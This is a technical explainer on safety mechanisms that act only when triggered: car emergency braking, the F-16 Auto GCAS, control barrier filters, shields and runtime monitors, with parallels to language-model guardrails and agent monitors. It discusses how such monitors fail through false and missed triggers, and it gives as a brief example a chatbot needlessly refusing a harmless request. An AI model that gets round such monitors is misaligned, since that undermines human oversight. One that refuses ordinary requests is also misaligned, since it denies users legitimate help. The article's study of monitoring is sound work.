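# Safety interventions that act only when triggered and leave normal behavior unchanged

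## What a triggered safety intervention is

A triggered safety intervention is a protective mechanism that runs alongside a system and acts only when some test comes out positive. It then changes a command, hands control to something else, or blocks an output. The rest of the time, the system should behave as if the mechanism were not installed. Engineers add such mechanisms to cars, aircraft, robots and power converters, and AI developers add similar ones to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

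Automatic emergency braking, which most recent cars have, is a triggered safety intervention. It applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft from the Australian Department of Infrastructure that reproduces the United Nations rule for passenger cars, requires the system to signal the brakes for a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared when it detects an imminent collision. The system may release the brakes once the danger has passed or lessened, and the driver can cancel the braking at any point, for instance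 by flooring the accelerator.

This example contains all the parts. The unmodified system is the car and its driver without automatic braking, and the nominal behavior is what they do on an ordinary road. The trigger is the test for an imminent collision, and the intervention is the braking. The return to normal is the rule that ends the braking and leaves the driver in charge again.

Control engineers use a slightly different breakdown. Their safety filters sit between a controller and a machine and alter commands only when safety requires it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists three components of a safety filter: a monitor, which is the trigger; a fallback policy, which can keep the machine safe; and an intervention scheme, which determines how the fallback overrides the original command. The list omits the return to normal, which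 should be a separate item. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes unlatched mechanisms, which give control back as soon as the triggering condition clears, from latched ones, which keep it until a separate release condition holds.

Their main example of a latched mechanism is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system holds a recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Releasing control too early would put the aircraft back in danger, and holding it too long would keep the pilot from flying a plane that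 is already safe.

### Why designers want no effect in normal use

The controller that a safety intervention is added to has usually taken a lot of work to develop. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024), which tests a filter on a simulated power converter, describes industrial controllers that engineers have tuned meticulously and evaluated at length. Industrial standards also often require pre-certified behavior in normal operation. If engineers change that behavior, they have to revisit the tuning, the testing and perhaps the certificate. Schneeberger and colleagues report that industry frequently passes over one popular type of safety filter for this reason, and they call preserving the old behavior "a strict engineering requirement".

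A safety mechanism that acts only when triggered also leaves less to analyze. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) examines how much stability a controller loses when a filter is added. The analysis covers only the periods when the filter intervenes, because the rest of the time the system is exactly the original one, which the paper assumes its designer has already made robust enough. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also replace the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, since the mechanism's guarantee does not depend on how the controller works. They add that this does not justify using the mechanism with a controller that nobody has confidence in.

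A triggered intervention also has to be acceptable to the people who use it. The requirements for Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Pilots could switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

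Retraining a language model to respond better to dangerous requests can also change its answers to harmless ones, because the model computes every answer from the same set of numbers, its weights. Developers therefore have to retest all of its normal behavior to know whether it changed. A mechanism outside the weights leaves them unchanged. For instance, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) presents guardrails for AI agents (models that take actions as well as produce text) that can filter the actions of any base model without retraining it.

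### States and commands, tokens and activations

In control engineering, the *state* is the list of numbers that describes a machine at one moment. Wang and colleagues describe a car on a race track with five numbers, two for its position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The *controller*, which can be a program, a neural network or a person, turns the state into a *command*, such as an acceleration. The command changes the state, the controller responds to the new state with another command, and the cycle repeats.

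A safety mechanism sits between the controller and the machine. Write $x$ for the state, $u_{des}$ for the command that the controller wants, $u_b$ for a backup command and $u_{act}$ for the command that reaches the machine. The simplest mechanism that Hobbs and colleagues describe is then

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_b & \text{if the trigger fires at } x \\ u_{des} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

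The second line guarantees that the intervention changes nothing when the trigger doesn't fire. This follows from how the mechanism is built, so it needs no experiment. The formula doesn't specify how often the trigger fires during ordinary operation, which has to be proved or measured separately. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters by the set of states in which each leaves the controller's command unchanged, and a filter with a larger set interferes less often.

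A trigger can fire when nothing is wrong, mostly because it has to fire early. Hobbs and colleagues consider a car that drives straight at a wall and can brake at no more than one unit of deceleration. At distance $d$ from the wall, the highest speed from which it can still stop is $\sqrt{2d}$. If the braking limit is 1 metre per second squared, that speed is 2 metres per second with two metres left and 1 metre per second with half a metre left. A car above that speed will hit the wall whatever the controller does next. The trigger therefore has to act on a prediction, which depends on a model of the car, the road and the sensors, and any part of that model can be inaccurate.

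A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. This computation runs through a stack of *layers*, each of which produces a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token in the text. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to the final probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and runs the model again. A *refusal* is a reply that declines the request.

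Because sampling is random, the same question can get two different answers even with no safety mechanism installed. "Unchanged" therefore has to mean either that the probabilities stay the same or that the text stays the same when the random draws are the same.

Text generation corresponds fairly well to a control problem, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the command, and the model as the controller. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) takes the monitor, the fallback policy and the switch between them directly from control engineering and applies them to a generative AI's outputs to a person. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier-type filter to steer text generation away from a toxicity threshold, though so far only in simulations on a small model.

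The analogy is weakest on what counts as unsafe. An engineer can specify where the wall is, but deciding whether a paragraph is toxic takes judgment. A filter that relies on a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) inherits the classifier's mistakes, even if the mathematics around it is sound. The training method in *From Refusal to Recovery* has a related limitation, because it needs simulators that reliably indicate whether an outcome was safe, and these don't exist for many kinds of agent.

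### The four outcomes of a trigger

A trigger has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it fires and whether the run would have been unsafe without it. It is correct if it fires on a run that would have been unsafe or doesn't fire on an acceptable one. A false trigger, or Type I error, occurs when it fires on a run that would have been acceptable anyway. A missed trigger, or Type II error, occurs when it doesn't fire on a run that turns out unsafe.

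The figures below are invented. They describe 10,000 runs, of which 100 would have ended badly.

| | Would have been unsafe | Would have been acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 95 (correct firing) | 99 (false trigger) | 194 |
| Trigger stays silent | 5 (missed trigger) | 9,801 (correct silence) | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of unsafe runs on which the trigger fires, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. The *false-trigger rate* is the share of acceptable runs on which it fires, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Despite this low rate, slightly more than half of all firings in the table are false triggers, because acceptable runs are so much more common than unsafe ones. If only 10 runs in 10,000 were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, there would be about ten false triggers for every correct firing.

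A trigger's false-trigger rate can be much lower per step than per run, because many triggers run their test at every step, many times in one drive or once per token. If a trigger fires needlessly on one step in a thousand, independently each time, the chance of at least one false trigger over an acceptable run of 1,000 steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

False triggers are hard to count even in principle, because the definition depends on what would have happened without the intervention, and nobody can observe that once the car has braked. The Auto GCAS developers avoided this problem by using a standard based on pilots' judgment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The developers used the results to set a threshold 1.5 seconds before the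 last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. A recovery that starts after that threshold does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Vehicle regulators use staged driving tests instead. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014), a United Nations rule for trucks and buses, requires that emergency braking "shall take no action in normal driving situations". The test is much narrower than the requirement. The vehicle drives at 50 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart, and the system must neither warn nor brake. The American rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In that test, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce.

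A pass shows that the trigger did not fire in that scene, but real roads contain many others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records a September 2025 discussion in a UN working party, prompted partly by press coverage of false braking, in which the French representative said that France's market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. These were not confirmed faults, and they give no rate without the number of kilometres driven. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, is also still collecting evidence. Its November 2026 release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, asks for data on false-positive braking and proposes moving the main compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031.

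An intervention can trigger correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Under the UN passenger-car rule, a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h on a good dry road must stop in time, but at 60 km/h it may still hit the vehicle at up to 35 km/h. The trigger works in both cases, but the brakes may not be able to stop the car in time at the higher speed.

### Four families of mechanism

A *control barrier function filter* replaces a command with the closest one that meets a mathematical safety condition. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes it as leaving the command unchanged if it is already admissible. A *Simplex switch* transfers control of the machine to a simpler, verified backup controller. *Gated activation steering and token filters* work while a language model is writing. The gate determines whether to add a steering vector, a direction that pushes the model's activations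 toward some behavior such as refusal. The filter blocks or replaces individual tokens. A *refusal trigger* makes the model or the service around it decline a request when a separate classifier flags it or when its wording contains a cue that the model learned in training.

A learned cue differs from the other mechanisms because training it into a model changes the model's weights. The other mechanisms have a branch that passes the original command, activation or token through unchanged. A learned cue has no such branch, so even whether the model behaves the same when the trigger is inactive has to be measured.

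### Two meanings of "transparency"

The word "transparency" has two largely unrelated senses across these fields. Researchers in runtime enforcement, who study monitors that correct a program while it runs, call a monitor transparent if it leaves every acceptable run unchanged. A plainer name for this is the *pass-through property*. Hobbs and colleagues use "transparency" for something closer to openness, as when F-16 pilots learn about Auto GCAS in training and see its indicators on the head-up display. A better word for that is *disclosure*, which means that users learn that a mechanism exists or that it has just acted. A chatbot whose hidden classifier never fires on a harmless request has the pass-through property without disclosure. The reverse is true of a chatbot that announces its filter on the front page but refuses to explain how to kill a stuck computer process.

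## Specifying which behavior must stay unchanged

Proving or testing that a system "behaves as if the mechanism were not installed" requires first deciding which runs are acceptable and what counts as the same behavior. Researchers in runtime enforcement developed precise definitions for monitors that guard against untrusted programs.

### Soundness and the pass-through property

A *run* is the sequence of actions a program takes, such as opening a file and then sending data. The monitor receives the actions the program attempts and determines which are carried out. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) classifies monitors by what they can do to this sequence. The simplest can only stop the program. Others can also suppress single actions or insert new ones, and an *edit automaton* can do all three.

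Write $\sigma$ for the run that the program attempts, $M(\sigma)$ for the run that comes out of the monitor, and $P(\sigma)$ for the statement that $\sigma$ obeys the rule. Ligatti and colleagues ask for two things:

$$\text{Soundness:} \quad P(M(\sigma)) \ \text{ for every } \sigma$$

$$\text{Pass-through:} \quad \text{if } P(\sigma), \text{ then } M(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

The symbol $\cong$ means "is equivalent to". In some systems, for example, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once, so a monitor that drops the second close still produces an equivalent sequence of actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends both requirements to programs that may never end, such as servers. It also studies a strict version in which the output must match the input action for action.

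In this example, a program can take three actions: *read* a secret file, *send* data over the network, and *close* the file. It may not send anything after it has read the file. The table shows what four monitors do with a run that obeys this rule and a run that breaks it.

| Monitor | Output for "send, read, close" (obeys) | Output for "read, send, close" (breaks) | Sound | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
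| Blocks everything | nothing | nothing | yes | no |
| Allows everything | send, read, close | read, send, close | no | yes |
| Stops the program at a forbidden send | send, read, close | read | yes | yes |
| Drops only the forbidden send | send, read, close | read, close | yes | yes |

A monitor that blocks everything is sound because an empty run breaks no rule. Ligatti and colleagues point out that such a monitor can enforce any property, though often not usefully. A monitor that allows everything leaves acceptable behavior unchanged but fails to stop violations.

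The pass-through requirement is only as strict as the chosen meaning of "equivalent", so a specification that doesn't define the word guarantees very little. The only substantial restriction Ligatti and colleagues place on the definition is that two equivalent runs must either both obey the rule or both break it. A designer could therefore declare all rule-abiding runs equivalent to one another. The monitor that blocks everything would then have the pass-through property, because its empty output would count as equivalent to "send, read, close".

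### Two claims about a silent trigger

When designers say that a mechanism leaves normal behavior unchanged, they are usually relying on two claims:

- (a) If the trigger stays silent throughout a run, the output is identical to what the unprotected system would have produced.
- (b) The trigger stays silent on every acceptable run.

Together these imply the pass-through property, but neither is enough alone. A chatbot filter that fires on every message satisfies (a) trivially, because there are no runs on which it doesn't fire.

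Claim (a) is often true by construction, as in the formula for $u_{act}$ above, as long as the trigger has no side effects. For example, it must not write to memory that the controller uses or take so long that commands arrive late. A trigger that consists of extra instructions in a language model's prompt fails this condition because the instructions change the model's input for every reply.

Claim (b) is true by construction only when the trigger tests exactly the rule that defines an acceptable run. The monitor for the secret file checks every action and fires only when the next one would break the rule, so it can't fire on a run that obeys the rule. Few rules outside computer security are this easy to test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of guardrails for AI agents that use tools, lists four ways in which these agents fit the classical assumptions poorly. The test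 for a violation may be fallible, effects may be irreversible, actions carry unlimited amounts of data, and untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes. If the test is fallible, as a classifier is, (b) is no longer true by construction.

*VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for "skills", which are packages of tools and documentation that extend an AI agent. Its rules are formally defined, so it is clear exactly when a run breaks them, but the monitor still made errors. In an evaluation on 152 labeled runs and 216 executions of real skill packages, it missed about one violation in 24 (95.8% recall), and about one alarm in ten was false (89.6% precision). These figures don't give the false-trigger rate, which also depends on the number of acceptable runs.

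For some AI agents, (b) can be proved, but only relative to a formal rule. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that its method restricts an agent only where a written contract requires it, given a model of how the agent's tools work. If the contract forbids something that ordinary users need, the method will block the agent from doing it and the proof will still be correct. The paper cites earlier work on why a formal agreement can miss the intended objective. Control engineers face the same issue when they prove that a trigger never activates in a *nominal region*, a set of states meant to cover normal operation.

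### Grades of sameness

Because a language model samples its outputs randomly, "unchanged" can mean several things. Each of the four definitions below is looser than the one before it and allows more to go wrong.

The strictest standard is *identical output given the same random draws*. Engineers can test it by fixing the random numbers, running the system with and without the mechanism, and checking that the two texts match character for character. The standard covers only the output, so the mechanism may still make the system slower or more expensive. A mechanism can also fail the test for a harmless reason. If the trigger takes one number from the random generator that the model uses, every later token gets a different draw and the text changes, even though no reply has become more or less likely.

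That mechanism does meet the next standard, *identical output distribution*, which requires every possible reply to a given prompt to keep its original probability. Individual replies can still differ, so a developer investigating a complaint can't switch the mechanism off, rerun the prompt and expect the same text. The standard also has to apply to whole replies rather than to each word separately. Suppose a model writes two words, each independently "yes" or "no" with equal probability. A mechanism that makes the second word repeat the first still gives each word a 50% chance of being "yes", but it makes the reply "yes no" impossible.

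A *nearly identical distribution* allows a small difference, which needs a unit. A common one is the *total variation distance*, the largest change in probability that any set of replies undergoes:

$$d(p, q) = \max_{A} \, |p(A) - q(A)|$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the distributions without and with the mechanism, and $A$ ranges over all sets of replies. If the distance is 0.001, a harmful reply that the original model never gave could now appear once in a thousand replies. Small differences per token also add up, so if the distance is at most 0.0001 at each token, the distance over a 1,000-token reply can reach $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 0.095.

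*Equal average benchmark scores* is a much looser standard than the other three, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. With the mechanism, it gets 50 of those wrong and 50 of the other 200 right. The score is still 80%, but 100 answers have changed. If the 50 new errors are all in questions about medicine, the model is worse for doctors and the average does not show it. The score also does not measure tone, length, or performance on any kind of request that the benchmark leaves out.

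If a mechanism has a pass-through branch, designers can often claim the strictest grade of unchanged behavior, at least when the trigger has not fired. A learned cue has no such branch, so a finite sample can at best support the claim that two distributions are close.

### Shields and minimum interference

A monitor for a physical device usually can't stop the program or hold an action back, because the device needs an output at every step. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) instead introduces a *shield*, which reads a hardware design's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output in the same time step. An algorithm builds the shield from a short list of safety rules without analyzing the design, which may be too complex to verify or come from a supplier who doesn't reveal how it works.

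Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The rules are that the two roads may never have green at once, that both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three rules, but no car would ever cross. They therefore add a second requirement, *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield may change an output only when necessary, and as little as possible.

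They express this with two measures. One, $d^L$, gives the severity of the design's violation and is zero if the design obeys the rules. The other, $d^\sigma$, gives the difference between the design's output and the shield's. An optimal shield enforces the rules and also satisfies

$$d^\sigma \le d^L$$

on every run. If the design commits no violation, the right side is zero, so the shield must leave the output alone.

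An optimal shield therefore can't deviate from the design before a violation is unavoidable. Suppose it did deviate while some continuation of the run was still free of violations. On that continuation, $d^L$ would be zero, but $d^\sigma$ would already be above zero, and by definition it can't decrease as the run gets longer. The inequality would fail, so the shield would not be optimal.

This result depends heavily on what counts as "unavoidable". Bloem and colleagues give an example where the design's output can lead to a state in which the next input alone decides whether the system becomes unsafe. A shield can change outputs but not inputs, so it has to act one step earlier, before the dangerous input arrives. Their practical method therefore treats a violation as unavoidable if the worst-case future inputs would lead to it. If the harmful input never comes, the shield has altered a run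 that would have stayed safe, which is a false trigger when judged by what would actually have happened.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace an unsafe choice. It has to meet two requirements:

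- **Correctness.** Every run of the shielded agent obeys the safety rules, and at least one action is always available.
- **Minimum interference.** The shield forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety.

"Could" refers to an *abstraction*, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. In the worst case the tank gains 6 litres in that time, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

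Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, while water is flowing in and out at 1 litre per second. The level would safely stay at 95, but the shield still blocks the action because the abstraction also allows the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield can interfere less and still work in every environment that fits the abstraction. Each action the shield blocks could lead to a violation in at least one of those environments, whatever the agent did afterwards.

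Better knowledge of the environment therefore reduces false triggers. If engineers knew that the inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, the same arithmetic would allow the valve to stay closed until the tank held 96 litres. An abstraction that underestimates the inflow is more dangerous than one that overestimates it. If the real inflow were 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even though the valve opened at 93 litres, and the proof of correctness would not apply.

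A version of claim (b) holds for shields, although it concerns agents rather than single runs. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, calls a shield *minimally correct* if it is correct and, for every agent, intervenes only in situations where every other correct shield would also intervene. He proves that such a shield never interferes with a correct agent, one that obeys the rules in every possible run. An agent that opens the valve at 95 litres isn't correct in this sense, even if the tank happens not to overflow, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

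Such a shield doesn't always exist. Cano Córdoba gives the example of an agent with two actions, *a* and *b*, that must choose *a* at least once. A correct shield has to force an *a* at some point, since otherwise an agent could choose *b* forever. But however long the shield waits, it will interfere with an agent that would have correctly chosen *a* one step later. For Bloem's safety rules, which require the agent to keep out of bad states, Cano Córdoba proves that a minimally correct shield exists whenever the rules can be enforced at all.

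### After a violation

The pass-through property restricts what a monitor does to acceptable runs, but not how much it may alter a run that breaks a rule, even if the violation is brief and trivial. In the secret-file example, the monitor that stops the program and the monitor that drops only the forbidden send are both sound and have the pass-through property, but they affect the program's user very differently.

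*Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection with a server that receives a request, sends one answer and then logs the exchange. A faulty version sometimes answers twice before logging the exchange. One monitor removes the second answer and then suppresses all of the server's later output, including the log entry. This monitor has the pass-through property because it never disturbs a correct server, but a single duplicate answer makes the faulty server unusable. A better monitor removes only the duplicate, so the server can log the exchange and continue.

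*Eventual transparency* is a stricter proposed requirement. If the system reaches a point after which its behavior obeys what remains of the rule, the monitor must leave it unchanged from then on. This implies the ordinary pass-through property, since a system that obeys the rule from the start is at such a point immediately. The requirement also gives a formal test of whether the monitor lets normal behavior resume. The monitor that stops the program at a forbidden send fails this test because it also prevents the program from closing the file afterwards, which would have been harmless.

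Aceto and colleagues also give a procedure that turns safety rules, written in a particular logic, into monitors that are sound and eventually transparent. However, eventual transparency applies only once *every* possible future of the system obeys the rule. The faulty server in the example reaches that point because it always behaves correctly after its duplicate answer. The definition does not protect a server that could repeat the mistake at any time, or a language model that could produce a forbidden text at any time, because neither ever reaches that point. For these systems, it is more useful to treat each request as a separate run and require the monitor to start afresh with each one.

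Bloem and colleagues define a *k-stabilizing* shield, which may deviate from the design for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a violation. For the traffic light, their tool found a shield with $k = 1$, which changes the output only at the moment of the violation. With a larger $k$, a second violation during the recovery period puts the shield into a fail-safe mode, where it enforces the rules permanently but no longer keeps its changes small. They justify this by assuming that violations are rare, and they describe a variant that restarts the count instead.

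### Delay

To enforce some rules, a monitor must hold actions back until it has seen more of the run. For example, a rule might require a program to close every file it opens. After "open", the run doesn't yet obey the rule, but a later "close" would repair it. A monitor that can only stop the program might block an acceptable run if it stops at "open", but if it lets "open" through, the program may end without closing the file. Ligatti and colleagues show that monitors that can only stop the program can enforce only *safety properties*, rules for which no later action can repair a violation.

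An edit automaton can hold back "open", simulate an open file for the program, and release both actions when "close" arrives. The output sequence is identical to the original, so it meets even the strict pass-through requirement, but "open" runs later than it otherwise would. Ligatti and colleagues therefore define *precise enforcement*, under which the monitor must release each action of an acceptable run before it processes the next. They recommend it for interactive programs, which often need the result of one action before they can continue.

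Some actions can't be held back in this way. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) repeats an email example from Ligatti and colleagues. A monitor can prevent a program from sending a message, but it can't simulate the sending, wait for the recipient's answer, check what the program does with that answer, and then decide whether to allow the message. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by whether a monitor can block them, insert them, do both, or only observe them. A specification for an AI agent needs a similar classification, because the agent may be able to make payments or send messages that nobody can take back.

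For a chatbot, the delay depends on how much text the monitor needs for each check. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and a reply has 500 tokens. If the monitor checks only complete replies, the user waits ten seconds for the first word, even when the intervention isn't triggered. If it checks blocks of 50 tokens, the wait falls to one second, plus the time for the check. But if the seventh block makes the whole reply unacceptable, the user has already seen the first six.

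## Building a control barrier function filter that stays inactive in normal operation

A shield chooses from a finite list of outputs, such as the colors of a traffic light. Cars, aircraft and power converters take continuously varying commands, so a filter for them can make corrections of any size. A control barrier function filter leaves unchanged any command that already meets its safety condition, so claim (a) holds by construction. Claim (b), that the filter stays inactive throughout normal operation, depends on the filter's design, and the most common design doesn't guarantee it.

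### The barrier condition

The *allowable set* contains every state that meets the safety requirement at this moment, such as every state in which a car is not touching a wall. In some of these states, the car is already too close to the wall to stop in time. The *safe set* is a smaller set that some controller can keep the machine inside indefinitely. A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if every run that starts in the set stays in it.

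A *barrier function* $h(x)$ turns the safe set into a number. It is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside, so it measures the remaining margin. To keep the machine inside, a filter only has to prevent $h$ from falling once it reaches zero. A filter that waited that long would have to correct the command abruptly, so the usual condition limits the fall earlier:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h$$

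Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under the current command, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. If $h$ is a distance and $\gamma$ is 1 per second, a margin of 5 metres may shrink at up to 5 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre at up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all. If the condition holds throughout a run, then $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero. This makes the safe set forward invariant.

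### The filter as a quadratic program

For many machines, the command enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$$

The term $f(x)$ describes how the state would change with a command of zero, and $g(x)$ describes the effect of the command $u$. The rate $\dot h$ is then also linear in $u$, and the filter solves this problem at every step:

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \gamma h(x) \ge 0$$

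The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve many times per second.

With one condition and no limits on the command, the solution has a formula. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, write $\eta$ for the left side of the constraint when $u$ is the original command $u_{des}$. In the simplest version, which weights all directions of the command equally, the filter is

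$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } \eta \ge 0 \\[4pt] u_{des} - \dfrac{\eta \, g^\top \nabla h}{\|g^\top \nabla h\|^2} & \text{if } \eta < 0 \end{cases}$$

The trigger is the test $\eta < 0$, and the second line is the intervention. The correction is proportional to the shortfall, so a command that barely fails the test changes only slightly, whereas a Simplex switch replaces the whole command at once.

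The same idea works for machines whose state can jump. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a pendulum that bounces off a wall. The filter adjusts the force on the pendulum between impacts and the bounciness of the contact at each impact.

### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle drives toward a wall at a commanded speed $u$, in metres per second, and must keep a gap of at least 2 metres. If $d$ is the current gap, the margin is $h = d - 2$ and shrinks at speed $u$. The barrier condition becomes

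$$u \le \gamma (d - 2)$$

The vehicle already has a good controller, which commands a speed of $\min(5,\ 2(d-3))$. It drives at 5 metres per second until the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres, then slows down and stops at 3 metres, so it never needs the filter. The table shows what the filter does anyway, with speeds in metres per second.

| Gap (m) | Nominal command | Limit, γ = 1 | Speed sent, γ = 1 | Limit, γ = 10/7 |
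|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter slows the vehicle everywhere between 7 metres and 4 metres. The vehicle takes 0.92 seconds to cover that stretch, compared with 0.76 seconds without the filter. These corrections are all false triggers, since the vehicle would have stopped a metre short of the limit without them.

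The filter acts only when the command violates the condition, so it can act even when the state is safe. At 6 metres, it acts although the vehicle has a margin of 4 metres. At 2.1 metres, the margin is only 10 centimetres, but the filter does nothing because the nominal command is to back away at 1.8 metres per second.

A larger $\gamma$ removes the false triggers. The nominal command comes closest to the limit at a gap of 5.5 metres, where the command is 5 metres per second and the margin is 3.5 metres. If $\gamma$ is at least $5/3.5 = 10/7$ per second, the command meets the condition there and at every other gap of 2 metres or more. The filter then never changes this controller's commands, which proves claim (b).

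### The cost of acting late

A filter with a large $\gamma$ starts late and then has to brake hard, so a very large $\gamma$ is not always the best choice. Suppose the controller fails and commands 5 metres per second all the way to the wall. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter starts to slow the vehicle at 7 metres, with an initial deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. With $\gamma = 10$, it starts at 2.5 metres and needs 50 metres per second squared, about five times the acceleration of gravity. The safety proof still holds, but only because the example assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly.

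The time between updates also limits $\gamma$. If a digital filter updates its command every $T$ seconds, the margin after one step is at least $(1 - \gamma T)h$, so the margin can become negative if $\gamma T$ exceeds 1. With updates every 50 milliseconds, $\gamma$ can therefore be at most 20 per second.

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, build this limit into the condition itself:

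$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1 - s)\, h(x_k), \qquad 0 < s \le 1$$

The parameter $s$ is the largest share of the margin that the machine may use in one step. With $s = 1$, the filter changes a command only if the next state would otherwise leave the safe set. With a small $s$, it acts earlier and more gently. Wabersich and colleagues tested values from 0.2 to 1 on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. The filter took at most about 28 microseconds per step, and smaller values gave earlier, smoother corrections after a sudden change in the desired voltage. They recommend small values for machines with slow actuators or noisy measurements, and values near 1 if keeping the nominal controller's performance matters most.

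The wall example also simplifies by treating speed as the command. An autopilot usually commands acceleration, and acceleration does not appear in $\dot h$, which is just minus the speed. As Hobbs and colleagues note, the basic condition works only if the command affects the first derivative of $h$. Otherwise engineers need a higher-order condition. One version, which Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analyze, is

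$$\ddot h + (\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)\dot h + \gamma_1 \gamma_2 h \ge 0$$

If both constants are 1 per second, a vehicle that is 7 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more. The guarantee now also limits the starting speed, to 5 metres per second for a vehicle that starts 7 metres from the wall.

### Guaranteeing a nominal region

In the wall example, one line of algebra gives a $\gamma$ that keeps the filter inactive. Most machines have several interacting state variables, and engineers would have to tune $\gamma$ by simulation, which can't cover every state. Schneeberger and colleagues instead specify that the filter must leave the original controller's command unchanged throughout a nominal region, which engineers choose to cover normal operation. This region lies inside the safe set, which lies inside the allowable set.

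The nominal region must be forward invariant under the original controller, meaning that a run that starts in the region stays in it. Otherwise, a run could start in normal operation and soon reach states where the filter can act. For the vehicle and the wall, gaps between 5 and 8 metres would be a poor choice, because the vehicle leaves that range within about 0.6 seconds. Gaps between 2.5 and 8 metres would work, because the vehicle moves from any gap in that range to 3 metres and stops there. A suitable region always exists if the original controller steers the machine toward a resting point, or another stable pattern of motion, inside the allowable set.

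If the filter is inactive at every state in the region and the region is invariant, a run that starts there and follows the model never leaves, so the filter never acts. This proves claim (b), at least for such runs. Engineers still have to check that the region covers what users consider normal.

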